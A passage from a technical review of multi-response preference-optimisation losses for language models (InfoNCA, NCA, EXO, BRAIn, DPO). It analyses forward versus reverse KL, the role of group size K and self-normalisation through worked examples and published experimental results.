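The rule that about exp(KL(π*‖μ)) samples are enough works best when log(π*/μ) stays close to its average, which is common in large systems. But with 0/1 rewards, this log-ratio takes only two values. Suppose μ gives a correct answer once in a thousand samples, and α is small enough that the target policy π* is correct half the time. KL(π*‖μ) is then 2.76, and exp(2.76) is about 16. A group of 16 samples contains a correct answer only 1.6% of the time, so 16 is far too few.

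Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, found a condition that avoids this problem. They studied estimates of small probabilities, but their proof also covers the case where the "event" is every possible response, which makes the quantity they analyse Ẑ/Z. For a series of ever harder problems, Ẑ/Z converges to one exactly when the ratio π*(y|x)/μ(y|x), for y drawn from the target, becomes negligible compared with K. In the example, that ratio is 500 for a correct answer, so K has to be well above 500. This also fits the ceiling on NCA, which can multiply probabilities by at most K and so needs a K above 500 if the target makes good responses 500 times as probable.

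With InfoNCA, a small K slows training but does not change the optimum. With four responses per group and a success rate of one in a thousand, 99.6% of groups contain no correct response and contribute nothing to the first step, and the average push on the gap is 0.003 instead of 0.499. A thousand responses contain about one correct response, whether they form one group or 250. That correct response's push at the start of training is 0.50 in a group of a thousand and 0.75 in a group of four. When correct responses are this rare, the total number of responses per prompt matters most.

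### The log K ceiling

Van den Oord and colleagues used the InfoNCE loss to estimate how much information a context carries about what follows. Their estimate is log K minus the loss. The loss is a cross-entropy and cannot be negative, so the estimate cannot exceed log K, even if the true amount is far larger.

The same calculation with the ideal InfoNCA loss gives an estimate of KL(π*‖μ). At the optimum,

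log K − L_ideal = KL(π*‖μ) − E[ (Ẑ/Z) log(Ẑ/Z) ]

The last average is never negative, so the estimate is never too high. In the running example with K = 4, the estimate is 1.39 − 1.07 = 0.32, while the true divergence is 0.51. For the normally distributed rewards above, the divergence is 50, but an estimate from four responses cannot exceed 1.39.

This ceiling applies to values calculated from the loss and to NCA's optimum, whose KL divergence from μ cannot exceed log K because no ratio exceeds K. It does not apply to the policy that InfoNCA learns. Even with K = 2, InfoNCA can fit a ratio of 5 or 500, because the softmax can express any gap between two implicit rewards.

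For one group of K samples, the lowest value of the practical loss is the entropy of the soft labels. Subtracting it from log K gives the KL divergence of the soft labels from equal weights. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) studies the average of this divergence over groups as an estimate of KL(π*‖μ). The average converges to the true value as K grows, and the paper proves that it exceeds that value by less than log 2 ≈ 0.69 at any K. A numerical search suggests that the largest possible excess is nearer 0.15. Earlier bounds required limits on the importance weights or their higher moments, but this one assumes only that KL(π*‖μ) is finite and that μ and π* give nonzero probability to the same responses.

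InfoNCA's average loss, which starts at log K, can therefore never fall by more than KL(π*‖μ) + 0.69 on groups drawn from μ. In the running example, it falls by 0.18 at K = 4. A small drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that training has failed.

Phan and colleagues also proved that soft best-of-K is never further from μ than the target is:

KL(s_K‖μ) ≤ KL(π*‖μ)

At K = 4 in the example, the two sides are 0.11 and 0.51. At finite K, NCA's optimum thus always changes the reference model too little. The average of their estimate, 0.18, is also an upper bound on the left side, and it can be computed from the soft labels alone. They checked the bounds on a problem with eight possible outputs, which is small enough to calculate the distribution of s_K exactly. The estimate followed the true divergence closely whether the high rewards were on common or rare outputs. In their tests, averaging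 over 16 groups was usually enough.

Sanz-Alonso uses the same quantity to monitor importance sampling. Dividing K by the exponential of this quantity gives an effective sample size between 1 and K. The effective sample size is 2.3 for the group with one correct answer among four, and almost exactly 1 at Chen and colleagues' default α whenever only one response has the top rating. The measure can be misleading, because a group of four wrong answers has the maximum effective sample size of 4 even though it contains none of the correct answers, which hold half of the target's probability.

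### Responses from other models

So far all responses have come from μ. In datasets such as UltraFeedback, they come from other language models. Let ν be the distribution from which those responses are sampled.

As with responses from μ, π* fits InfoNCA's soft labels in every group. Changing ν only changes how often each group appears, and so the positive weight on its loss. The fitted policy therefore has the same probability ratios as π* among the responses that ν can produce, but the loss does not constrain it on other responses. With a fixed dataset of four responses per prompt, the loss determines the ratios among those four, and the rest of the policy depends on how the model generalises.

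For NCA, the expected loss now separates soft best-of-K samples drawn from ν from ordinary samples of ν. Even with unlimited K, the optimum is

exp( r_θ(x,y) ) = exp( r(x,y)/α ) / Z_ν(x)

where Z_ν(x) is the average of exp(r/α) over ν instead of μ. Suppose a stronger model, right half the time, writes the responses for the running example. Z_ν is then 5, and the target ratios are 1.8 for correct answers and 0.2 for wrong ones instead of 5 and 0.56. Multiplied by μ, these give a total probability of 0.36. No policy can have that total, so training has to compromise, and the lowest loss is at a policy that is right 21% of the time instead of 50%. In this example, better training data makes the final policy worse.

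The responses in a real dataset cover only a tiny part of what a model can write, so the policy can avoid the compromise by moving the missing probability to responses outside the dataset. But the level that NCA was designed to fix is still wrong by a factor of Z_ν/Z, which is 2.8 here.

BRAIn corrects for the source of the responses by including the ratio μ(y|x)/ν(y|x) in the soft labels. The best policy is again π*, and with many samples the loss approaches the forward KL divergence from π*, as it would with samples from μ. Pandey and colleagues' theorem requires that ν can produce every response that the policy can.

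This correction needs the probability that ν gives each response, which is often unavailable when the responses come from a commercial model. It can also make the weights very uneven. If μ gives each token of a 200-token response a probability only 5% higher than ν does, the weight of the whole response grows by a factor of about 17,000, and one response may then dominate its group. InfoNCA avoids both problems by omitting the correction, which does not change the optimum if the model can represent π*.

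### When the model cannot represent the target

If no available policy matches the soft labels in every group, training trades errors in some groups against errors in others. The weights of the groups determine this trade-off, so the missing factor Ẑ/Z, the value of K and the source of the responses all affect the learned policy.

None of the theorems above covers this case, but a small example shows the effect. Suppose training can change only how often answers show their working. The reference model shows working in half of its answers. Answers with working are correct 18% of the time and answers without it 2%, so the reference model's overall accuracy is still 0.1 and Z is still 1.8. The target policy π* shows working in 67.8% of its answers. The table gives the share of answers with working that minimises each loss.

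| K | Ideal loss | InfoNCA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 67.8% | 56.4% |
| 4 | 67.8% | 59.8% |
| 8 | 67.8% | 63.1% |
| Limit of large K | 67.8% | 67.8% |

The ideal loss gets the share right at every K, because the restricted policy can still match the target on the one feature it controls. InfoNCA gives too much weight to groups in which every answer is wrong. The soft labels within such a group are equal, so these groups pull the policy back towards the reference model's 50%. This does no harm in a flexible model, which can learn to treat wrong answers with and without working equally and to favour correct ones, but the restricted model has to treat all answers with working alike.

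Language models are far more flexible than this, but one set of parameters determines the probabilities of all their responses, and training usually stops long before the optimum, so some of the same bias is likely in practice.

For a single prompt, multiplying each group's loss by that group's Ẑ would remove the bias, but it would also restore the unstable raw exponential weights that Lu and colleagues started from.

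## Does it matter in which direction the two distributions are compared?

InfoNCA gives each of the K responses a soft label p_i, computed from the rewards, and a prediction q_i, computed from the policy. Up to a constant, its loss is the forward KL divergence KL(p‖q). EXO, the method of Ji and colleagues, uses the same p and q but minimises the reverse KL divergence KL(q‖p). A sufficiently flexible model would learn the same policy from either loss. Ji and colleagues argue that real language models are not flexible enough for this, and that reverse KL gives them a better policy.

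### The two losses on one group

For one prompt, the losses are

InfoNCA: Σ_i p_i log( p_i / q_i )

EXO: Σ_i q_i log( q_i / p_i )

InfoNCA pushes the log-probability of response i with weight p_i − q_i. Differentiating the EXO loss gives the weight

q_i [ KL(q‖p) − log( q_i / p_i ) ]

The bracket compares how far the policy overrates response i with how far it overrates the responses on average.

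In the group of four with one correct answer, the soft labels are 0.75 for the correct answer and 0.083 for each wrong one, and every prediction starts at 0.25. Both losses start at 0.549, but their gradients differ. For EXO, log(q_i/p_i) is −1.10 for the correct answer and +1.10 for each wrong one, which averages 0.55. The push on the correct answer is therefore 0.25 × (0.55 + 1.10) = 0.41, compared with 0.50 for InfoNCA. The table compares the two losses at other values of the gap, which is the correct answer's implicit reward minus that of each wrong answer (β = 1).

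| Gap | Prediction for the correct answer | InfoNCA push | EXO push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −4 | 0.006 | +0.744 | +0.037 |
| 0 | 0.250 | +0.500 | +0.412 |
| 1 | 0.475 | +0.275 | +0.299 |
| 2.20 | 0.750 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.948 | −0.198 | −0.089 |

The largest difference is in the top row, where the policy gives the correct answer almost no probability. InfoNCA pushes that probability up strongly, while EXO's push is 20 times weaker because of the factor q_i.

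The sizes of the rewards also matter more in EXO. At the start of training, its push on response i is (r_i − r̄)/(αK), where r̄ is the group's average reward. This has no upper limit as α shrinks, whereas InfoNCA's pushes stay between −1 and 1. If α = 0.01 and one response is rated one point above three others that are tied, the first push on the best response is 18.75 in EXO and 0.75 in InfoNCA.

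EXO's first update is also a standard update in reinforcement learning. Methods such as GRPO sample a group of responses and weight each one in the update by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this update equals the gradient of the reverse KL divergence over the group, as long as the policy is still the one that produced the responses.

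### What EXO becomes as K grows

With many responses from μ, the group's averages of π_θ/μ and exp(r/α) approach 1 and Z(x). Each q_i then approaches π_θ/(Kμ) and each p_i approaches π*/(Kμ). Putting these into the EXO loss turns the sum over the group into an average over the policy, which is KL(π_θ‖π*). This is Theorem 3.2 of Ji and colleagues, and for β = 1 it says that, as K goes to infinity,

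∇L_EXO = ∇KL(π_θ‖π*) = −(1/α) ∇( E_π[r] − α KL(π_θ‖μ) )

The second equality follows from the identity in the first section, by which the KL-regularised objective equals α log Z(x) − α KL(π_θ‖π*) for every policy. EXO therefore moves the parameters in the same direction as ideal reinforcement learning would, even if the model cannot represent π*. (For other values of β, the blend of policy and reference model described earlier takes the place of π_θ.)

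Ji and colleagues' K-response version of DPO, called soft-label DPO below, has the same form as InfoNCA. By Theorem 3.3, the same substitution turns its gradient into that of KL(π*‖π_θ).

Both theorems need unlimited K. For a finite group, the EXO loss can be rewritten, up to a constant, as

−(1/α) [ Σ_i q_i r_i − α KL(q‖u) ]

where u gives every response the weight 1/K. This is the original objective with the K responses standing in for all possible ones. At the start of training, its average gradient already has the right direction and is only too small, by a factor of (K−1)/K. With four responses in the running example, EXO's average push on the gap is 75% of its limit, while InfoNCA's is 42% of its own. EXO loses this advantage as the policy moves away from μ, because its weights then contain increasingly uneven ratios π_θ/μ.

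### When the policy cannot match the labels

Under the target policy π*, q equals p in every group, so both losses are zero. As with BRAIn, no other policy achieves this when K is above one. EXO also leaves the constant C(x) free, as InfoNCA does, so it does not prevent all the sampled responses from becoming less probable together.

If no available policy matches the target p in every group, the two losses penalise different errors most heavily. Forward KL is large when the policy gives almost no probability to a response that is common under the target, while reverse KL is large when the policy often produces a response to which the target gives almost no probability.

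Suppose an answer consists of two sentences, and readers want both to be formal or both to be casual. A consistent answer has reward 1, a mixed one has reward 0, and exp(1/α) = 49. The model can only choose the style of each sentence independently, with the same probability of being formal each time. In the reference model, this probability is one half.

| Policy | Both formal | Mixed | Both casual | Score on the objective |
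| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model μ | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.50 |
| Target π* | 49% | 2% | 49% | 0.83 |
| Best fit, forward KL | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.50 |
| Best fit, reverse KL | 95% | 5% | 0.06% | 0.66 |

Minimising forward KL gives a policy that matches the target's average of one formal sentence per answer, so half its answers are of a kind that has little probability under the target. This is called mean-seeking behaviour. Minimising reverse KL gives a policy that mostly uses one good style and drops the other, which is called mode-seeking behaviour (a mode is a peak of a distribution). Under reverse KL, a mostly casual policy would do as well as a mostly formal one.

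A real language model conditions its second sentence on its first, so it can easily avoid this failure. To show that some limits remain, Ji and colleagues cite a proof that models which generate one token at a time cannot represent every distribution of the form μ exp(r/α)/Z. The proof concerns the hardest cases and doesn't establish how far an ordinary alignment target is from the distributions these models can represent.

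Reverse KL does not always give the more extreme policy. In the previous section's example, training could change only how often answers show their working. Of the answers that show working, 18% are right, compared with 2% of the rest. For each loss, the table gives the resulting share of answers with working and the score on the objective. The reference model scores 0.100.

| K | InfoNCA: share | InfoNCA: score | EXO: share | EXO: score |
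| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 56.4% | 0.1065 | 58.7% | 0.1070 |
| 4 | 59.8% | 0.1069 | 58.7% | 0.1070 |
| 8 | 63.1% | 0.105 | 58.7% | 0.1070 |
| Limit of large K | 67.8% | 0.099 | 58.7% | 0.1070 |

In the limit, minimising forward KL gives the policy the same share of answers that show working as the target has. That share is high partly because the target keeps the correct answers and drops many wrong ones, which the restricted policy cannot do. The resulting policy scores slightly below the untrained model. EXO finds the best available share at every K, because the rewards enter its loss linearly and differences in reward among answers of the same kind average out. Under other restrictions on the policy, EXO's result can also depend on K.

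InfoNCA does best at K = 4 here because its pull back towards μ at small K happens to offset forward KL's tendency to produce too large a share.

### EXO for pairs

When the data contain only a preferred and a rejected response, the natural labels are 1 and 0. Reverse KL then divides by zero, and the loss is infinite for any policy that gives the rejected response some probability. Ji and colleagues therefore use the labels 1 − ε and ε, with ε = 0.001. With m for the margin between the two implicit rewards, the loss is

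σ(m) log( σ(m) / (1−ε) ) + σ(−m) log( σ(−m) / ε )

Smoothing also gives the loss a finite optimum at m = log(999) = 6.9, whereas DPO with hard labels has none. The value of ε affects training too, because the push on the preferred response is σ(m) σ(−m) (6.9 − m), which starts at 1.73 and would be larger with a smaller ε.

| Margin m | DPO push | EXO push |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.19 |
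| 0 | 0.50 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

DPO gives the most weight to the pairs that the policy gets most wrong, while EXO gives the most weight to pairs near the boundary and little weight to the worst ones.

### The 2024 experiments

Ji and colleagues first used a task where they could measure the true reward. GPT-2 large continued the openings of film reviews, and the reward was a classifier's log-odds that the review was positive. They plotted the average reward of each saved version of the model against its KL divergence from the starting model, using 512 openings with four continuations each. A method is better if it produces a higher average reward at the same divergence.

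EXO had the best curve both when learning from pairs and when learning from a reward model. Soft-label DPO improved on ordinary DPO with four responses but became worse again with eight. Ji and colleagues attribute this decline to the mean-seeking behaviour of forward KL. EXO's curves began to converge as the number of responses, K, grew.

They then trained Pythia-2.8B on human preferences for summaries of Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and for helpful dialogue. For soft-label DPO and EXO, they drew four responses per prompt and scored them with a reward model trained on the preference data. The table shows how often each judge preferred the model's output to the response people chose in the dataset.

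| Method | Summaries, reward model | Summaries, GPT-4 | Dialogue, reward model | Dialogue, GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, pairs | 23.7% | 30.5% | 65.1% | 37% |
| EXO, pairs | 60.1% | 55% | 76.7% | 51% |
| Soft-label DPO, K = 4 | 39.8% | 41% | 81.3% | 49% |
| EXO, K = 4 | 76.4% | 64% | 87.2% | 60% |
| PPO | 58.3% | 52% | 74.0% | 52% |
| Best of 128 samples | 75.8% | 60% | 98.2% | 63% |

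GPT-4 judged only 100 prompts per task, each twice with the order of the responses swapped, so each of its percentages has a standard error of about five points. The 23-point gap between EXO and soft-label DPO on summaries is too large to be due to chance, but EXO's 12-point lead over PPO is less certain. In another test, with ChatGLM2-6B on general instructions, EXO beat its closest competitor by 10 points according to GPT-4 and by 5 according to human judges.

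### Is the direction the reason?

The decline at K = 8 fits the mean-seeking explanation. More responses bring soft-label DPO closer to true forward KL, and the worked example has the same rise and fall, though it cannot reproduce the whole result because all its policies lie on a single curve of reward against divergence. If finite K were the only problem, eight responses should have done better than four. But the evidence comes from one small task, with α and β fixed at 0.1 for both values of K.

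Ji and colleagues also estimated and plotted the probabilities of 256 sampled continuations for several prompts, using models trained on pairs. EXO matched the target well where the reference model gives high probability, while DPO gave too much probability to unlikely continuations. These plots do not establish that the model lacked capacity, because ordinary DPO can shift probability to responses outside its training data even when the model is flexible.

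PPO has the same reverse-KL objective as EXO, so if the direction explained the results, PPO should clearly beat soft-label DPO. It does on summaries, by 52% to 41%, but on dialogue it leads by only 52% to 49% in GPT-4's evaluation, and the reward model scores soft-label DPO higher. PPO also does worse than EXO on both tasks, so the results depend on how well a method optimises its objective as well as on the objective itself.

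Tuning may account for part of EXO's lead. Ji and colleagues varied α and β only for EXO. On dialogue, with αβ held at 0.05, EXO's win rate as judged by GPT-4 ranged from 52% to 60%. They used the best of these settings, α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, for both EXO and DPO. Soft-label DPO scored 49% with that setting and might have done better with another.

The same settings can also move the policy by different amounts. Suppose one summary scores a point above three equal ones, so that at α = 0.1 its label favours it by a gap of 10. When the policy's gap reaches 3, InfoNCA's gradient has fallen to 17% of its starting value, but EXO's has fallen only to 42%. The optimiser, Adam, largely cancels constant differences in gradient size, but not differences in how quickly the gradient shrinks. EXO may simply have trained further. Ji and colleagues write that both methods converged within one pass through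 the data, but they report no KL divergences for the summary and dialogue models. The film-review test is stronger evidence because it compares models at equal KL divergence.

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) supports the explanation that the two directions differ in how training proceeds. It analyses a distribution over a few categories, each with its own adjustable score, so capacity is not a limit. Forward and reverse KL reach the same optimum, but reverse KL redistributes probability more aggressively during training. Label noise might also explain the result of the comparison on pairs, since EXO pushes only weakly on pairs that the model badly misjudges, which would help if many of those pairs were mislabelled.

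### Later work on both sides

Later papers name the two directions inconsistently, so readers have to check the formulas. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls InfoNCA's direction "backward" KL. *f-PO* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) calls DPO's direction "reverse" and EXO's "forward". Here, "forward" means KL(target‖policy).

Some other work also supports reverse KL, which EXO uses. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) replaces forward with reverse KL for image models, also because reverse KL is mode-seeking. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) proves a better error bound for a reverse-KL method, which depends on how well the data cover the possible reward functions rather than the possible policies. The bound holds because the method uses the collected responses only to fit the reward model. EXO also uses a fixed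 sample of responses to train its policy, so the bound does not directly apply to it.

An experiment by Sun and colleagues points the other way. They trained Llama 3 models on four fresh responses per prompt and compared InfoNCA's loss, which minimises forward KL, with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that follows the gradient of the KL-regularised objective and so minimises reverse KL. A large reward model both supplied the rewards and judged the results. Against the starting model, the 70-billion-parameter version won 85.7% of comparisons with InfoNCA's loss and 78.5% with RLOO, while the 8-billion-parameter version won 78.6% and 77.9%. The larger model therefore did no worse with forward KL, but it had only one final run per method and RLOO's training broke down partway, so stability may explain more of the gap than direction does.

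Han and colleagues put both directions into one family of losses, Σ_i p_i f(q_i/p_i). Choosing f(u) = −log u gives InfoNCA's direction, and f(u) = u log u gives EXO's. Their most competitive results came from α-divergences, which interpolate between the two, rather than from either direction itself. This α is unrelated to the reward temperature.

For reasoning tasks, several groups now prefer forward KL because they want models to keep more than one way of solving a problem. Qu and colleagues fitted the same soft labels in both directions, on models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and describe the forward version as exceptionally competitive. A low forward KL loss also guarantees that a response with a substantial soft label keeps a minimum share of the prediction. Their reference distribution is the policy just before each update rather than a fixed starting model.

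Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, blame reverse KL for the tendency of reinforcement learning to settle on the first solution that works. They add a term to GRPO that matches the policy to the softmax of the rewards in each group. On optimisation puzzles presented as images, the quality of solutions rose from 38.4% to 43.1% of a reference solver's, and average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.5% to 44.5%. The term used without GRPO reached only 38.5% on the puzzles, so the gain comes from combining the two. The experiment does not test forward KL, because the term is the squared difference between p and q, which is the same in both directions.

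GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, dispute the premise that the direction determines how varied a model's answers are, and argue that the shape of the target matters more. If the reference model produces one correct method nine times as often as another, and both have reward 1, then π* keeps that ratio at every α. When α is small, even small differences in reward concentrate π* on the responses with higher reward. A policy that fits such a target perfectly will lack variety whichever KL divergence it minimised. GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the target by raising the rewards of good but improbable responses. Their experiments vary the direction of the penalty that ties the policy to μ, which also changes the target, so they do not compare InfoNCA with EXO.

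Lambert questions the assumption that a policy has a single peak. A pretrained language model already has many, so reverse KL can move one of them towards the target while leaving the others unchanged. Forward KL may take probability away from existing abilities to cover the target. On this view, reverse KL can preserve more of a model's breadth than forward KL, the opposite of what the two-sentence example suggests.

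## What have experiments found when more responses are used per prompt?

Chen and colleagues link the benefit of a larger K to a better estimate of Z(x). For InfoNCA this cannot be the whole explanation, because the optimum does not depend on that estimate. A larger K also gives the model more text and more rewards per prompt, takes more computation, and widens the gap between the best and worst responses. If rewards are normally distributed, that gap averages 1.1 standard deviations for two responses, 2.1 for four and 4.1 for 32. An experiment that varies only K cannot separate these effects.

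### From two responses to four

Chen and colleagues varied K on UltraFeedback by using two, three or all four of the rated responses to each prompt. Each set of responses included the highest-rated one, so only the number of other responses changed. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that could already follow instructions, making one pass through the data. To save memory they used QLoRA, which compresses and freezes the model and trains small added matrices. The table gives MT-bench scores, rescaled to 100, and AlpacaEval scores, which measure how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to that of an older reference model.

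| Responses per prompt | MT-bench, InfoNCA | MT-bench, NCA | AlpacaEval, InfoNCA | AlpacaEval, NCA | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 73.8 | 73.2 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 81.9 |
| 3 | 75.9 | 73.3 | 90.2 | 90.3 | 82.4 |
| 4 | 76.3 | 75.2 | 92.4 | 90.3 | 83.5 |

The average rises by 1.6 points, but the AlpacaEval scores are uneven. InfoNCA's score dips at K = 3 before rising sharply, and NCA's barely changes. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a score near 90% has a standard error of about one point. The MT-bench scores rise at every step, but that benchmark has only 80 questions, and the table doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs. Chen and colleagues also report a consistent gain from K = 2 to K = 4 across several values of α and β, which is better evidence than a table of results at a single setting.

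The best response stayed the same, so the gain must come from the additional worse responses rather than from better examples to imitate. The ratings of these worse responses hardly matter, since at α = 0.01 a response rated one point below the best has a soft label of practically zero. The K = 4 runs also processed twice as much text as the K = 2 runs, and the comparison includes no K = 2 run of twice the length.

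Sun and colleagues ran the same loss on Llama 3 models and found no significant gain from using more responses per prompt. They used 120,000 prompts from chat logs and sampled the responses from the starting model. For K = 2, they paired the highest-reward response with a random other one, so here too the smaller groups contained a strong response. As in their comparison with RLOO, they used one reward model both to supply the rewards and to judge the results. The table shows how often the trained model beat the starting model, with 95% confidence intervals over three training runs for the smaller model.

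| Model and test prompts | K = 2 | K = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8B, chat logs | 69.1% ± 1.5 | 70.2% ± 1.5 |
| 8B, AlpacaEval | 72.8% ± 0.8 | 72.3% ± 0.3 |
| 70B, chat logs | 78.7% | 77.1% |
| 70B, AlpacaEval | 80.9% | 81.0% |

The smaller model's average reward on the chat prompts rose from 5.496 to 5.525, and the two confidence intervals do not overlap. Training with K = 2 had already produced a much larger gain, from 5.284 to 5.496. Sampling new responses during training also made a much larger difference than using more responses per prompt. With K fixed at 4, it raised the win rate on chat prompts from 70.2% to 78.6% for the smaller model and from 77.1% to 85.7% for the larger one.

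The source of the responses may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. UltraFeedback's responses come from different language models, so a third or fourth may contain a kind of mistake that the second does not. Four samples from one model are probably more alike. The choice of benchmark may matter as much. When Sun and colleagues compared two sets of training prompts, the average reward and the win rate rose steadily, while MT-bench scores fluctuated too much to be informative.

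### The same responses under different losses

Giving several losses the same responses makes it easier to separate the effect of better normalisation from the effect of more information. Chen and colleagues compared InfoNCA and NCA with the two DPO variants that use all four UltraFeedback responses to each prompt. The last column shows results from people comparing answers to MT-bench questions.

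| Loss | MT-bench | AlpacaEval | Human win rate against DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, best and one random response | 7.34 | 90.60 | 50.0% |
| DPO, best against each of the others | 7.22 | 91.60 | 58.1% |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.29 | 48.1% |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.35 | 56.9% |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.31 | 59.4% |

GPT-4 ranked InfoNCA first on both benchmarks, but the human judgements do not support that ranking. People preferred DPO with three pairs over ordinary DPO about as often as they preferred InfoNCA over ordinary DPO. MT-bench questions have two turns, so one judgement per turn gives 160 comparisons and a standard error of about four points. The differences between the three highest win rates could therefore be due to chance.

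The DPO baseline is uncertain too. Chen and colleagues label it Zephyr-β, the name of a model that another group had released, so its training recipe may differ from the one used for InfoNCA. InfoNCA with K = 2, which is nearly the same loss as DPO at α = 0.01, scored 7.38 under Chen and colleagues' own recipe. Increasing K from 2 to 4 raised that score by 0.25 points. InfoNCA also stayed closer to the starting model than DPO did, with a KL divergence of 0.47 compared with 0.53, so moving further from that model does not explain its higher score.

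Pandey and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the softmax. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogues, sampled 32 responses per prompt and scored them with a reward model. Starting from DPO on 16 pairs, they changed one element at a time. The table shows how often two judges preferred the model's response to the one in the dataset. The first judge is the reward model used in training, and the second is Mixtral-8x7B, a separate language model.

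| Version | Training reward model | Mixtral |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO on 16 pairs of the model's own samples | 87.4% | 66.7% |
| The same pairs with soft labels | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| One softmax over all 32 responses | 93.3% | 73.9% |
| Full BRAIn, with fresh samples from the improving policy | 95.4% | 74.4% |

The single softmax brought the largest gain, more than four points with either judge. It used the same number of responses per prompt as the 16 pairs, so a larger sample cannot explain the gain. The 95% margins are about one point in the first column and 1.3 in the second. They cover only the choice of test prompts, not variation between training runs.

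However, the softmax also makes more comparisons. Sixteen pairs cover only 16 of the 496 possible pairings of 32 responses, and Pandey and colleagues suggest that comparing all 32 at once provides more information. Their ablation does not include soft-label losses on all 496 pairs, which would have separated the effect of making more comparisons from the effect of normalisation.

A softmax over many responses can also concentrate the update on the best response more than pairwise training does. Suppose a group of 32 contains an excellent response, a good one and 30 ordinary ones, with exponentiated rewards of 100, 9 and 1 each, respectively. When paired with ordinary responses, the excellent and good responses have soft labels of 0.99 and 0.90, so at the start of training DPO with soft labels pushes them up with similar weights of 0.49 and 0.40. In the softmax over the whole group, the weights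 are 0.69 and 0.03. A flexible model would reach the same optimum with either loss, but a training run of limited length may not.

### What happens without self-normalisation

In another ablation, Pandey and colleagues kept the 32 responses and changed only how the weights were normalised. When they replaced the self-normalised q_i in BRAIn's gradient with ordinary importance weights, which sum to one only on average, the win rate according to the training reward model collapsed.

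| Version | Dialogue | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BRAIn | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Ordinary weights in the subtracted term | 59.1% | 61.4% |
| No subtracted term | 58.3% | 61.1% |

In the running example, ordinary weights change a policy that already equals π*, which training should leave alone. In a group of four wrong answers, each has a soft label of 0.25 but an ordinary weight of 0.56/4 = 0.14, so the update pushes every wrong answer up with weight 0.11. If one of the four is correct, its soft label is 0.75 and its ordinary weight is 5/4 = 1.25, so the update pushes it down with weight 0.5. With self-normalised weights, all these pushes are zero.

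If the importance weights are exact, the subtracted term averages zero over many groups. Both ablated versions then have the same average gradient as weighted imitation, which would explain why their scores are so close. Pandey and colleagues attribute the collapse to noise in the gradient. They measured this noise in a toy problem with normal distributions, estimating each gradient 2,000 times from eight samples, and report that self-normalisation reduces it considerably.

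This is the clearest evidence for normalising over the group, but it concerns how to use a fixed set of responses and does not show that the set should be large.

### All pairs against one softmax

Zhang and Stratos (2026), in *ReNCE*, compared a softmax loss with an all-pairs loss, using hard labels. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with eight new responses per prompt, and measured log-ratios against a recent copy of the policy. For each loss, they used only prompts on which at least half of the responses were wrong. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. In the table, "correct" means a response with the highest reward in its group.

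| Loss on a group of eight | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| One random pair of a correct and a wrong response | 60.2% |
| All pairs of a correct and a wrong response | 60.2% |
| One softmax over all eight responses | 60.6% |
| Each correct response against all the wrong ones | 62.9% |

Using every pair was no better than using one, so the number of comparisons did not limit learning here. The softmax over all eight responses, which is InfoNCA's loss with α near zero, beat a single random pair by only 0.4 points. Most of the improvement came from leaving the other correct responses out of the denominator, as the last loss in the table does, so that two correct responses are never compared. InfoNCA gives tied responses equal labels, which pulls their log-ratios together.

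About three quarters of the 2.3-point lead over the ordinary softmax comes from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which each contain 30 competition problems. Zhang and Stratos evaluated each model four times, but repeating the evaluation does not measure how much results vary between training runs.

The small gain from the ordinary softmax is compatible with the larger gain in BRAIn. *ReNCE* uses only three reward levels: 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 for anything else. A softmax over many responses therefore has few differences in quality to learn from, whereas a learned reward model gives nearly every response its own score.

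### Where the gains level off

Pandey and colleagues also retrained their models with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 responses per prompt. BRAIn's win rate rose up to eight responses and then levelled off, while pairwise DPO's kept rising slowly. The training reward model was the only judge, and a win rate around 95% leaves little room for improvement. Its scores can also be misleading. It rated DPO trained on the model's own samples 33 points above DPO trained on human-labelled pairs, but there was no difference between the two when Mixtral was the judge. The film-review experiment with EXO is another reason for caution, because soft-label DPO did worse there with eight responses than with four.

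*HPS* (2025) introduced a loss that concentrates on rejected responses that are hard to tell from good ones, and compared it with a Bradley–Terry version of DPO at 5, 20, 50 and 100 responses per prompt. For both losses, the reward and BLEU score (overlap with a reference text) of the model's output stayed stable as the number of responses grew. Only the implicit reward margins, which measure how widely the model separates preferred from rejected responses, changed much. By one measure, the margin with 100 responses was 2.04 for the new loss and −0.455 for DPO.

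Extra samples can also help a method that trains on only two of them. *DCRM* (2025) selects one pair per prompt from a pool of responses. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had a length-controlled AlpacaEval score of 12.6 before training, 22.4 after training with pools of five, and 23.4 with pools of eight. Each training example had two responses in both cases, so normalisation cannot explain the gain from the larger pool, which offers a better choice of pair. *DCRM* attributes the diminishing returns from larger pools to the limited variety of samples from a single model.

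### Varying K in online training

Much of the recent work uses online training, in which the model generates new responses as it improves. Very few of these experiments vary K in a softmax loss on a language model, and most of the evidence from comparisons at equal computation comes from other methods.

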